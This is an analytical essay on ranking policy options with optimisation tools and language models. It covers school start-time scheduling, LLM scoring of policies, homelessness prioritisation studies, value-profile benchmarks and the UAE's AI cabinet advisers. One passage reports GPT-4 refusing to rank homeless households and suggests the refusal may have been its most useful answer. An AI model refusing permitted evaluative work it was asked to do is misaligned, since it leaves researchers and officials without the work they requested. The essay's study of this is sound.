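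It is unclear how far the program pursued racial fairness. Goodman writes that the model optimized for equity under the district's guidelines, while Chang said that race "was not used as a factor". Ito thought that people who understood the aims would have considered the new schedule better overall. Nobody tested this before the withdrawal, although the Globe later published a simulation that let readers trade off cost, parents' preferences and students' health. Goodman suggests that families given such a tool earlier might have chosen more stability and less equity, but she thinks that whoever lost out would probably have objected to any plan.

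### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020 San Francisco's head of school operations asked Delarue for help. A new state law, SB 328, required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30 by July 2022. The district's schools started at 18 or 19 different times. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026) call the approach they developed for the district "interactive optimization."

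They gave up some accuracy to gain speed. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, a much simpler estimate of bus costs let them produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. (The lung dashboard also gained speed by replacing a slow simulation with simple formulas.) They narrowed the options to a few thousand "good enough" schedules and put them into a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked the constraints they wanted, and the spreadsheet returned the best schedules that met them. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) describes how officials could see the effects of their choices on bus costs, community preferences and disruption.

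Ticking a box is easier than setting a weight because an official who rules out early starts for elementary schools doesn't have to put a value on a child's sleep. She can see how much the rule adds to the bus bill before deciding whether to keep it. She therefore knows the amounts on both sides of the tradeoff, which Boston's survey had not shown parents. The researchers still made value judgements when they decided which schedules were good enough. Because they screened for cost, they probably would not have included a schedule that changed very little but needed many more buses among the few thousand.

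The San Francisco school district (SFUSD) had its new times by April 2021, four months after the first contact. Every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that the reform covered all 133 schools and saved more than $5 million a year. The district had forecast savings of about $3 million when it announced the new times (SFUSD, 2021).

The simpler method probably needed few extra buses. In an artificial district that Bertsimas and colleagues studied, spreading bus trips evenly over three start times took 151 buses, and optimizing which school got which time reduced the number to 136. Allowing many more start times saved only two more buses. These figures do not measure the error in San Francisco's rougher cost estimate, but they suggest that a district can limit itself to three start times without needing many more buses.

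### What the survey measured

In spring 2022, eight months after the change, the district and the researchers surveyed families and staff. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* cites a "comprehensive survey of approximately 27,000 parents and staff" as evidence that the approach worked, and INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes.

The number of replies was probably much smaller. Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster about the survey, analyses 6,304 responses. If 27,000 is the number of people invited, about 23 per cent replied, which fits the response rates on the poster, from under 10 per cent at some schools to almost 50 per cent at others. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral:

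| Respondents | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 2.90 |
| African American | 2.98 |
| Filipino | 3.14 |
| White | 3.24 |
| Two or more races | 3.25 |
| Asian | 3.41 |
| Pacific Islander | 3.68 |
| Parents who got their third choice of time | 1.84 |
| Parents who got their second choice | 2.73 |
| Parents who got their first choice | 4.09 |

Reweighting the answers to match the district's population changed the overall average by at most 0.04. Satisfaction was slightly lower at schools with higher response rates, so people who did not reply may have been no less satisfied than those who did.

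Getting the preferred time made far more difference to how happy people were than race did. If the three averages for parents apply to the whole sample, an overall average of 3.26 means between 39 and 63 per cent got their first choice. The survey therefore mostly shows that people were happy when they got the time they wanted. It can't show whether they would have been less happy if officials had chosen the same schedule without the spreadsheet.

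The sample also left out the students the law was meant to help. SFUSD (2022) invited only the families and staff of elementary and K–8 (kindergarten to eighth grade) schools.

### Dependence on analysts

The general lesson Delarue and colleagues draw from San Francisco is that officials know what a schedule must achieve but cannot compute one, and the researchers who can compute one do not know those goals. In an earlier abstract with the same title, Lian called this a chicken-and-egg dilemma. The three researchers use a simple mathematical model of two teams that need each other's results to argue that reducing this dependence helps more than making either team more productive. They conclude that districts should invest in better interactive tools before faster algorithms.

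Suppose each question from officials waits three days in a queue and then takes analysts half an hour to compute. A program ten times as fast saves 27 minutes per question but doesn't shorten the three-day wait. A spreadsheet that officials can use themselves removes the queue. The contrast with faster algorithms is a little overdrawn, though, because nobody would use a spreadsheet that took 30 minutes to answer. San Francisco's tool also needed to be fast, and the researchers achieved this by accepting a cruder cost estimate.

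San Francisco's quick decision fits this argument, although the law and the coming school year also put officials under time pressure. It is harder to credit the tool for the public's acceptance of the new schedule. In Boston, opponents could demand that the district keep the old schedule, and it did. San Francisco's high schools had to change their start times by law, whatever families thought of the method. But the law did not require new times for elementary schools, so it cannot explain why their families accepted them.

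The pandemic may explain some of that. When the district announced the new schedules, schools had not used the old ones for over a year. Most middle and high school students did not return to their classrooms until August 2021 (The Nation, 2024), the month the new times took effect. Families who were already rebuilding their routines had less to lose from a different start time than Boston's parents did in 2017.

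San Francisco's plan also changed start times much less than Boston's. By the district's count, 48 of 127 schools kept their start time and only 15 moved by an hour or more. The median change was between 15 and 30 minutes, compared with an hour in Boston. This was partly because San Francisco had an easier starting point. Its schools already started between 7:40 and 9:30, so none was more than 25 minutes from one of the new times. Its officials could also see disruption as they compared schedules, whereas Boston's officials had dropped disruption as a goal. Including disruption among the criteria may have mattered more than the spreadsheet, and a district could do that without any interactive tool.

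The researchers helped design both the reform and the survey they cite as evidence for it. Two of them had earlier presented Boston's vote as a success. The summary of their 2019 paper mentions the unanimous approval but not the protests, which appear only near the end, where the paper describes the plan as merely delayed. Their argument could still be right, but one successful city is weak evidence for it. A better test would give the tool to some of several similar districts, then compare how long officials took and how much families' schedules changed in districts with and without it.

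Martin has since tested a related idea with language models. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) replaced the spreadsheet with a chatbot that proposes schedules and revises them in conversation. They tested it on ten San Francisco schools, in nearly 3,500 conversations with principals, parents and officials simulated by another language model. Each simulated person had a hidden utility function that scored every schedule. The chatbot found the person's best schedule 65 per cent of the time in conversation, but only 17 per cent after a single exchange, even when the person tried to explain everything at the start.

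This supports the view that people need to see proposals before they can explain what they want. But each simulated person had fixed preferences and chose a schedule alone. Boston's families had to share one schedule, so many would have been disappointed even if a chatbot had identified every family's preferences perfectly.

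## Language models that rank policy options

A committee can ask a language model to fill in part of an explicit table, such as the criteria, scores or weights, and the ranking is then calculated from the table. Alternatively, it can describe the options and ask the model which is best, but then the weights stay implicit.

### Scores from GPT-4 for climate policies

*On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (Bina, Luong and colleagues, March 2025) reported a trial of the first method. The researchers used eleven criteria and 13 policies that American towns and counties consider, such as green roofs, plastic bag bans and congestion charges. Two criteria were about climate (cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer world), and the other nine were aspects of quality of life, including health, convenience, aesthetics and access to shops and services. In each prompt,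 the researchers described one policy and one criterion and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for a rating from 1 to 10.

The researchers gave all the criteria equal weight and ranked the policies with TOPSIS, a method that, as Wang, Zhang and Mu explain in *One for All* (2025), compares each option's distance from an ideal option and from the ideal's opposite. The standard version has five steps:

1. Divide each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores on that criterion, which makes different scales comparable.
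2. Multiply the results by the weights.
3. Construct two imaginary options, one with the best figure on every criterion and one with the worst.
4. Measure the straight-line distance from each real option to the best (d⁺) and to the worst (d⁻).
5. Rank the options by d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻), which runs from 0 to 1.

With equal weights, plan C from the earlier housing example scores 0.60, plan B scores 0.49 and plan A scores 0.38. The imaginary options depend on which real options are listed, so adding or removing a plan can change these scores.

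To check GPT-4's scores, members of the research group, mostly students, scored 21 policies on the nine quality-of-life criteria. GPT-4 also scored eleven of these policies. On those criteria, the TOPSIS rankings from both sets of scores put the same four policies first in the same order, led by "complete streets" (designing roads for walkers, cyclists and buses as well as cars). Bina and colleagues call this rough agreement and conclude that GPT-4 can supply a first draft for discussion.

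The human and GPT-4 rankings agree only at the top. Across all eleven policies, their correlation is 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the seven policies below the top four, it is −0.46, so the two orders tend to run in opposite directions. Food rescue programmes, which pass on food that would otherwise go to waste, come fifth in the human ranking and last in GPT-4's. This disagreement would matter to a town deciding how far down the list to spend, but not to one that wants only its best few options. The human scorers were not experts, and their group had written the descriptions in the prompts.

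Weighting the criteria equally also affected the ranking. Nine of the eleven criteria concern quality of life, so the two climate criteria together got only 18 per cent of the weight in a ranking of climate policies. When only those two are counted, complete streets drops from first to joint fourth, and electric vehicles for the town's own fleet rise from seventh to second.

Even equal weights did not give the criteria equal influence. GPT-4 gave food rescue 9 for moral considerations, but nearly every other policy got between 8 and 10, so the high score gave it almost no advantage. For aesthetics it got 2.5, while many others got 8 or more. Food rescue therefore lost far more on aesthetics than it could gain on moral considerations. This is the problem of weights and scales again, caused here by the spread of the model's ratings.

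Members can find inconsistent ratings when the scores are in a table. GPT-4 rated a ban on petrol leaf blowers 6 for adaptation and 4 to 5 for cutting emissions, although its explanation for the adaptation score described the ban as mainly about emissions. The two ratings came from separate prompts, so nothing made them consistent. A member who reads both can correct one and recalculate the ranking.

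### Criteria and weights from a model

A model can also supply the criteria and weights. In September 2026, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, tested whether four small models could carry out the whole of AHP, from listing the criteria to adding up the results. The test used 60 legal questions with known answers, such as whether a judge may ethically do a certain thing. These are the percentages of correct answers:

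| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 68.3 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| AHP instructions in one prompt | 66.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 | 78.3 |
| AHP in three successive steps | 43.3 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| AHP divided among fixed roles | 36.7 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| AHP divided among roles the system chose | not tested | not tested | 65.0 | 81.7 |

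Only GPT-4o-mini improved, giving at most five more correct answers out of 60. Mistral's accuracy fell by almost half when several copies shared the work. In another test, the models ranked ten leading universities, and AHP brought GPT-4o-mini's ranking closer to one published ranking but further from another.

With every model, the three-step version answered fewer questions correctly than the direct method, even though it most often produced the criteria closest to those that law students had chosen. Sensible criteria therefore do not reliably lead to a sensible result. People also found the method hard. An expert had trained the students, but Han and colleagues still had to discard 12 of their 20 sets of judgements as invalid or inconsistent.

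Unlike a legal question, a choice between housing plans usually has no right answer. The test can therefore show whether a model can follow the method, but not whether a cabinet should accept its weights for the criteria.

Extra training can make a model agree with experts, but it also hides how much weight they gave each criterion. Wang and colleagues (February 2025) tested models on grading suppliers, customer satisfaction and air quality. Without help, the models matched the reference answers about 60 per cent of the time. Open models trained on a small number of examples matched them about 95 per cent of the time. For suppliers, the reference answers came from a table that gave profit margin 56.5 per cent of the weight. A model trained on those answers learns to grade as if profit matters that much, but someone who sees only its grades cannot look up the figure and dispute it.

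### Policies on homelessness in four cities

The second way to use a model is to ask it directly. In *What Would an LLM Do?* (September 2025), Le Coz, Liu and colleagues gave six models dilemmas facing a homelessness charity, each with four possible policies. There were 40 dilemmas each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend (Indiana) and Macau, and ten that named no city. The models were Granite 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Mini, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1.

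Apart from Granite, the models picked the same policy as one another in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the dilemmas, but their full rankings of the four policies differed more. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 between pairs of models. A tau of 0.31 means that two rankings agree on the order of about two-thirds of the pairs of policies, compared with half by chance. The reasons the models gave were more alike than their rankings, so models can give similar reasons while implicitly weighting criteria differently.

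Two experts from each city except Macau ranked the policies in ten local dilemmas:

| City | GPT-4.1 and an expert: same first choice | Tau | The two experts: same first choice | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 0.32 | 50% | 0.23 |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 0.28 | 50% | 0.50 |
| South Bend | 50% | 0.22 | 20% | 0.17 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other. Each city had ten dilemmas, and in South Bend the experts shared a first choice on two of them (20 per cent). When experts disagree this much, a model's agreement with them is a poor measure of whether its advice is good.

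When GPT-4.1 and the experts disagreed, GPT-4.1 tended to choose policies that protect life and health from immediate threats, while the experts more often chose policies that help people plan their lives or belong to a community. For people living in vehicles in South Bend, GPT-4.1 chose a supervised car park, and the expert chose grants to turn other buildings into homes. Either choice is defensible, but a charity that followed the model every time would gradually shift its money towards emergency protection without voting on that change.

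GPT-4.1 also wrote most of the dilemmas and policy options, which the researchers and local experts then reviewed. Le Coz and colleagues do not consider this circular, because ranking a fixed set of options is a different task from writing them. They are right about the ranking step, but whoever writes the options limits which policies can rank first.

The study then used a computer simulation of 80 people to compare GPT-4.1's choices with the expert's in three Barcelona cases where they disagreed. GPT-4.1's choices met the needs of the simulated homeless people slightly better. This is weak evidence because another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had translated each policy into changes in the simulated people's behaviour, so the result depends on that model's predictions of the policies' effects.

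### Households in need of housing in St. Louis

In *Street-Level AI*, published in August 2025, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues asked models to rank people instead of policies. They used the questionnaires of 1,584 households that had sought help with homelessness in St. Louis. The city ranks applicants by points, and one of its scoring systems, the VI-SPDAT, is used in more than a thousand North American communities.

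To protect the applicants' privacy, the researchers ran two small models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, on their own computers. They showed each model two households at a time, asked which should get the more intensive housing, and combined the answers into a ranking. Each model then did everything a second time. These are the rank correlations:

| Group | Households | Llama, first and second run | DeepSeek, first and second run | Llama and VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT |
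|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18 and −0.19 | 0.12 and 0.07 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07 and −0.20 | 0.22 and 0.17 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15 and −0.16 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

Each family took part in about 280 comparisons per run, so even a weak but consistent preference should have produced nearly the same list twice. A correlation of 0.13 suggests that Llama's answers depended very little on the families. A household's place on such a list is close to random, even though it looks like the result of an assessment. For example, living in a car moved a family slightly in one direction in Llama's first run and more strongly in the opposite direction in its second.

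Larger models were more consistent on an easier task. Eight of them, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared ten pairs of households from short tables and mostly gave the same answer each time the researchers repeated a question. But the models applied different principles when they saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again. GPT-3.5 favoured the household at higher risk 94 per cent of the time, which helps whoever is worst off, as St. Louis has chosen to do. The other seven favoured the household at lower risk, which helps whoever is most likely to do well. A city that switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would therefore also have changed the principle used to choose between households.

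A missing instruction may also explain some of the low agreement with the official scores. The prompt described the two kinds of housing and asked the models to prioritize a household, but it did not mention that the city puts the most vulnerable first. The official scores are also an imperfect standard. Researchers have criticized the VI-SPDAT as biased, and among families and young people it barely predicted who received intensive housing. Neither point explains why each model's own answers were inconsistent.

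### How to infer a tradeoff rate

Analysts can estimate implicit weights from choices, as they did with the old American lung rules, but a single choice only sets a limit on a weight. Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, asked 100 American crowdworkers and six models from 2023 and 2024 where to buy a basket of fruit. Three-quarters of the people chose to pay 11 per cent more to buy from a farmers' market rather than a chain store, while most of the models rarely did. For those people, buying at the market was worth at least the extra 11 per cent, but their choice doesn't show whether they would have paid 20 per cent more.

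To find the rate itself, someone has to vary the amounts until the choice flips. Suppose plan D saves £10 million more than plan E, plan E houses more people, and a model answers the question many times with different numbers:

| Extra people housed by plan E | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that choose plan E | 12% | 50% | 88% |

At 100 people the model is as likely to choose one plan as the other. It therefore treats £10 million as equal to housing 100 people, or £100,000 a person. The same calculation works with messier data if the analyst fits a curve such as

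P(E) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(an − bs)))

where n is the number of extra people housed, s is the extra savings in millions, and a and b are the implicit weights. The invented answers above fit a = 0.04 and b = 0.4. The ratio b/a is 10, which means that ten people count as much as £1 million.

This figure needs testing before anyone relies on it. If the savings double to £20 million, the choice should flip at 200 people. If it flips at 130, no single rate describes the model. The order of the plans may also matter. The choice might flip at 80 people when the prompt names plan E first and at 120 when it names plan E second. The value of housing one person would then lie somewhere between £125,000 and £83,000, and quoting only one of these figures would mislead a committee.

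Most published tests of models' values count how often a model chooses one value over another. These counts give an order of preference but don't measure how much of one value would make up for a loss in another.

### Efficiency against equality

The test closest to an allocation problem is the *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* by Shi, Ma and colleagues (October 2025). Twenty models each distributed a series of tasks among 12 smaller language models of differing ability. Each task represented a chance to work. Giving most tasks to the most capable recipients raises output but makes the shares less equal.

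Shi and colleagues measured efficiency as successful tasks divided by their cost. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, so 1 means that everyone received the same number of tasks. The overall score multiplies fairness by efficiency. The comparison includes three simple rules that use no language model to choose:

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
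|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (first of 20) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (fifth) | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thirteenth) | 0.525 | 48.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5 High (last) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |

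Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning that they put total output ahead of equal shares. The figures only partly support this. A model that put output first could have followed the efficiency rule and scored 122, but none of the 20 scored above 70. GPT-5 High's allocations were much less equal than the random rule's and only somewhat more efficient. The study offers another explanation, that the weaker allocators relied too much on each recipient's initial ability rating and too little on results. A test that records only outcomes has trouble distinguishing this kind of poor judgement from a preference for inequality.

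The overall score also contains a value judgement, because multiplying fairness by efficiency is only one way to combine them. By this measure, the rule that shares tasks out evenly beats every model. Someone who cared mainly about output would rank the same 20 models differently, putting Hunyuan-TurboS, with an efficiency of 69.5, first instead of fourth.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that the models' behaviour is easy to change. Shi and colleagues added four kinds of persuasion to the instructions of ten models: a promised reward for equal shares, a threatened penalty for unequal ones, an appeal to accepted standards, and an argument that fairness is good in itself. The reward and the threat each raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 7.3 and 6.3 points respectively. The other two had less than half that effect on fairness. Under the threat, Claude Sonnet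 4's fairness rose from 0.49 to 0.72 and its efficiency fell by about a quarter. Limiting the models to a one-sentence explanation had the opposite effect, and DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. An official who asks for brief answers to save time could therefore get a less equal allocation without meaning to.

### Growth against connection

In *Growth First, Care Second?* (February 2026), Chen, Choi and colleagues looked for implicit values in personal advice. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two options in each of 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o had first labelled every option with the one value that best explained it. The researchers merged the 2,288 labels into four groups: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection.

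They then calculated how often each group won against each of the others and averaged its three results. The benevolence and connection group came last for all three models. The exploration and growth group clearly beat it and also beat security, but its small lead over achievement could have been due to chance. The models gave security more weight and growth less weight in the women's forum than in the careers forum.

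The models may seem to undervalue relationships because of the dilemmas they were given. People who write to strangers about a friendship are often in a bad one, and leaving it may be good advice even for someone who values friendship highly. The study did not compare the models' choices with those of people facing the same dilemmas. It also did not vary how much growth was on offer or how much connection was at risk, so it cannot establish the rate at which the models trade connection for growth.

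### Models' values and people's values

In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (September 2026), Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues put the same questions to 1,649 American adults and 23 models from six families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Grok and DeepSeek). The study covers five values that an AI system might put first: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Each of its ten scenarios sets two of these values against each other. In one, a user with little money saved wants help writing an immediate resignation letter after a bad day. The model can write the letter as asked, which respects the user's autonomy, or first go through the user's finances, which the study counts as helpfulness.

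A profile is the share of a respondent's consistent choices that each value won. These are the values that came first:

| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 |

About 37 per cent of the participants therefore ranked a value first that no model ranked first. Mitic and colleagues recruited at least 100 people from each of five political groups across the spectrum and found that political identity made very little difference to the profiles (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1). If that holds more widely, a model could be balanced between left and right and still neglect what many people on both sides want most. It may not hold for policy choices, though, because the scenarios are about how an assistant should treat its user, and voters probably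 divide more by party over taxes or housing.

Each value appears in only four of the study's ten scenarios, so a respondent who answered all ten consistently could not give any value more than 40 per cent. This weakens one argument made by Mitic and colleagues, who stress that no model gives any value more than half its weight and that even the model that favours safety most gives it only 39.4 per cent. That model probably chose safety nearly every time it could. The shares are counts of wins in particular scenarios and should not be used as weights in a weighted sum.

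The evidence on autonomy is also limited because it comes from four scenarios that the researchers chose. Still, the gap between participants and models is hard to dismiss, because 80 per cent of participants gave autonomy more weight than the average model did. In a scenario about satire, 74 per cent of participants chose the autonomy option, while most models chose the other.

### How far to trust the inferred weights

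Order effects are the easiest to check. Chen and colleagues swapped the two options and found that 92.5 per cent of the choices stayed the same. Mitic and colleagues discarded every answer that changed with the order. Because a profile based on one wording was unreliable, they also worded each scenario in 21 ways, which gave 420 answers per model. Even so, four of the 27 models they tested were too inconsistent to include in the main comparison.

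Small changes in vocabulary seem to matter less. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (November 2025) had models pick the five most important values for responsible AI from a list of twelve, then repeated the task with synonyms for words such as "fairness". The top five stayed the same for seven of the eight models they studied most closely. But they had selected those eight for their stability, so other models might change their choices more.

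The type of question matters much more. When asked about values in general terms, the eight models chose fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability, the same five that a group of AI practitioners chose. When asked how important each value was for particular medical, banking, marketing and streaming systems, the models rated performance highest and safety near the bottom. Their rankings of software requirements were also inconsistent with the values they had stated. A committee should therefore not expect a model's stated values to predict its rankings.

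A test that forces a choice between two options cannot record that the options are equally good, that both are bad or that the question needs more facts. GPT-4 at first refused to choose between homeless households on the grounds that it was unqualified, and Pokharel and colleagues repeated the prompt until it chose. The refusal may have been its most useful answer. In the study by Mitic and colleagues, people whose answers changed with the order of presentation took nine seconds longer to respond, which suggests that they were torn. Discarding such answers produces a profile that overstates how firm a person's views are.

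Labelling each option with a single value is the weakest step. Moving to a city for a new job may bring growth, income and distance from a difficult family. If that option is labelled "growth" and wins, the win is counted for growth, even though income may have been the reason. Two of the researchers checked 800 of GPT-4o's labels and judged 92 per cent reasonable, but they did not check whether other labels would have been reasonable too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It can be avoided by describing options by amounts, as in the example of plans D and E, and varying one amount at a time.

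### Older results and newer models

Most of these results come from models that were no longer current in late 2026. The findings about instability are probably the most out of date. Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B were small even in 2025, and Mitic and colleagues found that newer versions answered more consistently than older ones in all six model families, with average consistency rising from 78 to 84 per cent. Larger current models would very likely produce more consistent lists of households than the two in the St. Louis study. But consistent lists can still be wrong, and a generally capable model can still allocate poorly, since GPT-5 High came last among the 20 models that Shi and colleagues tested.

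A new version of a model can shift its preferences in either direction, so findings about them may not hold for later versions. Arunasalam and colleagues found significant differences between models in 27 of 30 everyday tasks, often between versions from the same company. When a user asked for a restaurant bill with a tip, GPT-3.5 regularly added less than 10 per cent and Gemini nearly 20.

Mitic and colleagues also found that newer models favored autonomy less often in five of the six families, mostly in the two low-stakes scenarios, the resignation letter and the satire. In those scenarios, autonomy won 18 of 27 consistent answers from the oldest DeepSeek model and 1 of 35 from the newest. It fell to zero in the GPT, Gemini and Llama families, while Claude and Grok changed little. The numbers are small, but they show that if a government simply accepts software updates, its adviser's implicit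 weights may change without any official deciding to change them.

Checking a model for this is cheap. Mitic and colleagues put the cost of their 420 questions at about 40 cents to two dollars per model. A decision body could write its own questions, using the criteria and amounts it deals with, and ask them again whenever the model changes.

### Who shapes the weights

Language models are trained on text in which some places and opinions appear far more often than others. On the ten dilemmas that named no city, GPT-4.1 shared the South Bend expert's first choice 60 per cent of the time, the Barcelona expert's 40 per cent and the Johannesburg expert's 20 per cent. Le Coz and colleagues hypothesise that American text in the training data may have skewed the model's choices. But the comparison used only one expert per city and ten dilemmas, so the experts' own philosophies could explain the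 pattern equally well.

Developers then adjust the model, for example by training it on people's ratings of its answers or on a written set of principles. Chen and colleagues note that the ratings can pass on the raters' own values. Mitic and colleagues regard these two methods as the main ways a model acquires its ranking of values. They cannot say why several competing companies moved in the same direction, but they mention shared benchmarks, regulators' attention and concern about reputation as possible pressures. Yamani and colleagues found that the value choices of the eight models they tested correlated more strongly with those of AI practitioners (0.69 to 0.88) than with those of a representative American sample (0.37 to 0.53). This fits the idea that the people who build models influence what the models favour, but practitioners' views may also be overrepresented in writing about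 responsible AI.

The official who writes the prompt has final control over the criteria, within any neutrality rules the government has set for the models it uses. She chooses which facts to include, which options to list and whether to mention a criterion. In Johannesburg, telling four models to consider the local context brought their choices closer to the expert's. Adding a sentence that threatened a penalty for inequality shifted Claude Sonnet 4 towards equal shares by more than most of the differences between models in Shi and colleagues' table.

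Setting a model's criteria in the prompt can be useful. A city that wants to house the most vulnerable people first can say so in the prompt, and a cabinet that has agreed on weights can give them to the model or, better, ask it only for scores and apply the weights separately. But while the British committee on nuclear waste set its weights in front of an audience, an official can set a model's weights by typing a sentence before the meeting, and members who receive only the ranking can't tell that this happened.

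## AI advisers to cabinets and the rules they work under

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of his cabinet. Britain's cabinet has no AI member, but the officials who brief ministers have begun to use AI tools to find evidence and list options. Either arrangement can set the criteria for ranking options before ministers meet, and the main American, European and British rules on government AI would reveal little about those criteria.

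### The UAE's advisory member

According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the National Artificial Intelligence System was to join the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council, and the boards of all federal entities and government companies as an adviser in January 2026. The announcement does not mention a vote for the system. Its tasks were to support decision-making, analyse the councils' decisions in real time, give technical advice and make policies more efficient.

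Middle East AI News, a newsletter written with the help of AI, reports that the plan followed a successful trial in cabinet meetings. It links the system to a platform for drafting and monitoring laws, which the cabinet approved in April 2025, and says that platform made lawmaking 70 per cent faster. The 70 per cent figure was probably a target rather than a result, since two months is too short to measure how quickly a country makes laws.

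Much less is known about what the system has done since January 2026. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* says in one sentence that the system is an advisory member of all these boards. No example of its advice appears to have been published, nor any case in which ministers accepted or rejected it.

In April 2026 the prime minister renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a deputy prime minister, chairs it. The renaming accompanied a plan to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years to "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The council oversees this plan and also reviews policies, laws and strategies from federal entities and makes recommendations to the cabinet, as Dubai Media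 Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* explains. An AI adviser to the council could therefore influence a proposal before the cabinet sees it.

The council's meeting on 13 May 2026 covered proposed laws on healthcare, banking and tax, according to Sharjah24 (2026). AI was itself a subject on the agenda, which included a plan to introduce agentic AI across the federal government and a review of existing government models.

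On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved another tool, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialized AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the cabinet. They compare each subject with international practice and national priorities, and make recommendations from "an approved set of inputs and sources". The system also follows up on decisions around the clock. The technology site tbreak (2026), citing press reports, adds that it connects new topics to past cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation on each subject. The official announcement does not explain how the Advisor relates to the National Artificial Intelligence System, so it could be a successor, a component or a separate product.

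The closest thing to a report of such a tool in use comes from a lower level of government. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) covers the first meeting at which the government of Abu Dhabi, one of the UAE's seven emirates, used an agentic AI platform. The newspaper reports that AI tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes". The council approved a nursery project and an expansion of its strategy to make the emirate more liveable, but the tools' contribution to those two decisions is unclear.

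### What is known of the UAE's criteria

The four kinds of impact are the Cabinet AI Advisor's only published criteria, and they are very broad. The government has announced no measures, rating scales or weights for these criteria, and no rule for combining the results. For the three housing plans, social impact could mean the number of people housed, how well the homes suit families, or how far tenants have to move from their relatives.

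A system that gives one final recommendation must combine its advisers' assessments somehow. Having 32 advisers makes this harder to follow, because the number assigned to each subject can act as a weight. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of them specialize in finance, 10 in the economy, 8 in social effects and 4 in the environment, and that the system recommends whichever plan most of them prefer. The environment then has 4 of 32 votes, or 12.5 per cent of the weight, even if the designers were only thinking about how to divide the work. The real system may work differently, for example by passing all 32 assessments to one language model, which would make the weights implicit.

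The link to past cabinet decisions could also affect the weights. Ministers may reasonably want to know whether a proposal contradicts something they approved last year. But a system that learns to recommend what earlier cabinets chose will repeat their tradeoffs, including any that nobody had measured, like the weight on distance in the old American lung allocation rules.

The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that a government white paper on the related lawmaking system puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law". That ranking does not specify how many weeks of delay would be acceptable for a clearer law. The prime minister spoke of wanting "faster and more accurate decisions" with the Cabinet AI Advisor, but did not rank speed and accuracy.

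The supplier of the cabinet's tool is also unknown. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 partners joined FedAI, a shared platform for government AI, in November 2026, but does not connect any of them with the tool. The government wants at least 90 per cent of its agentic models and systems to run on its own secure infrastructure. That would help protect cabinet papers, but ministers would not learn from it whose model had ranked their options or when a new version replaced it.

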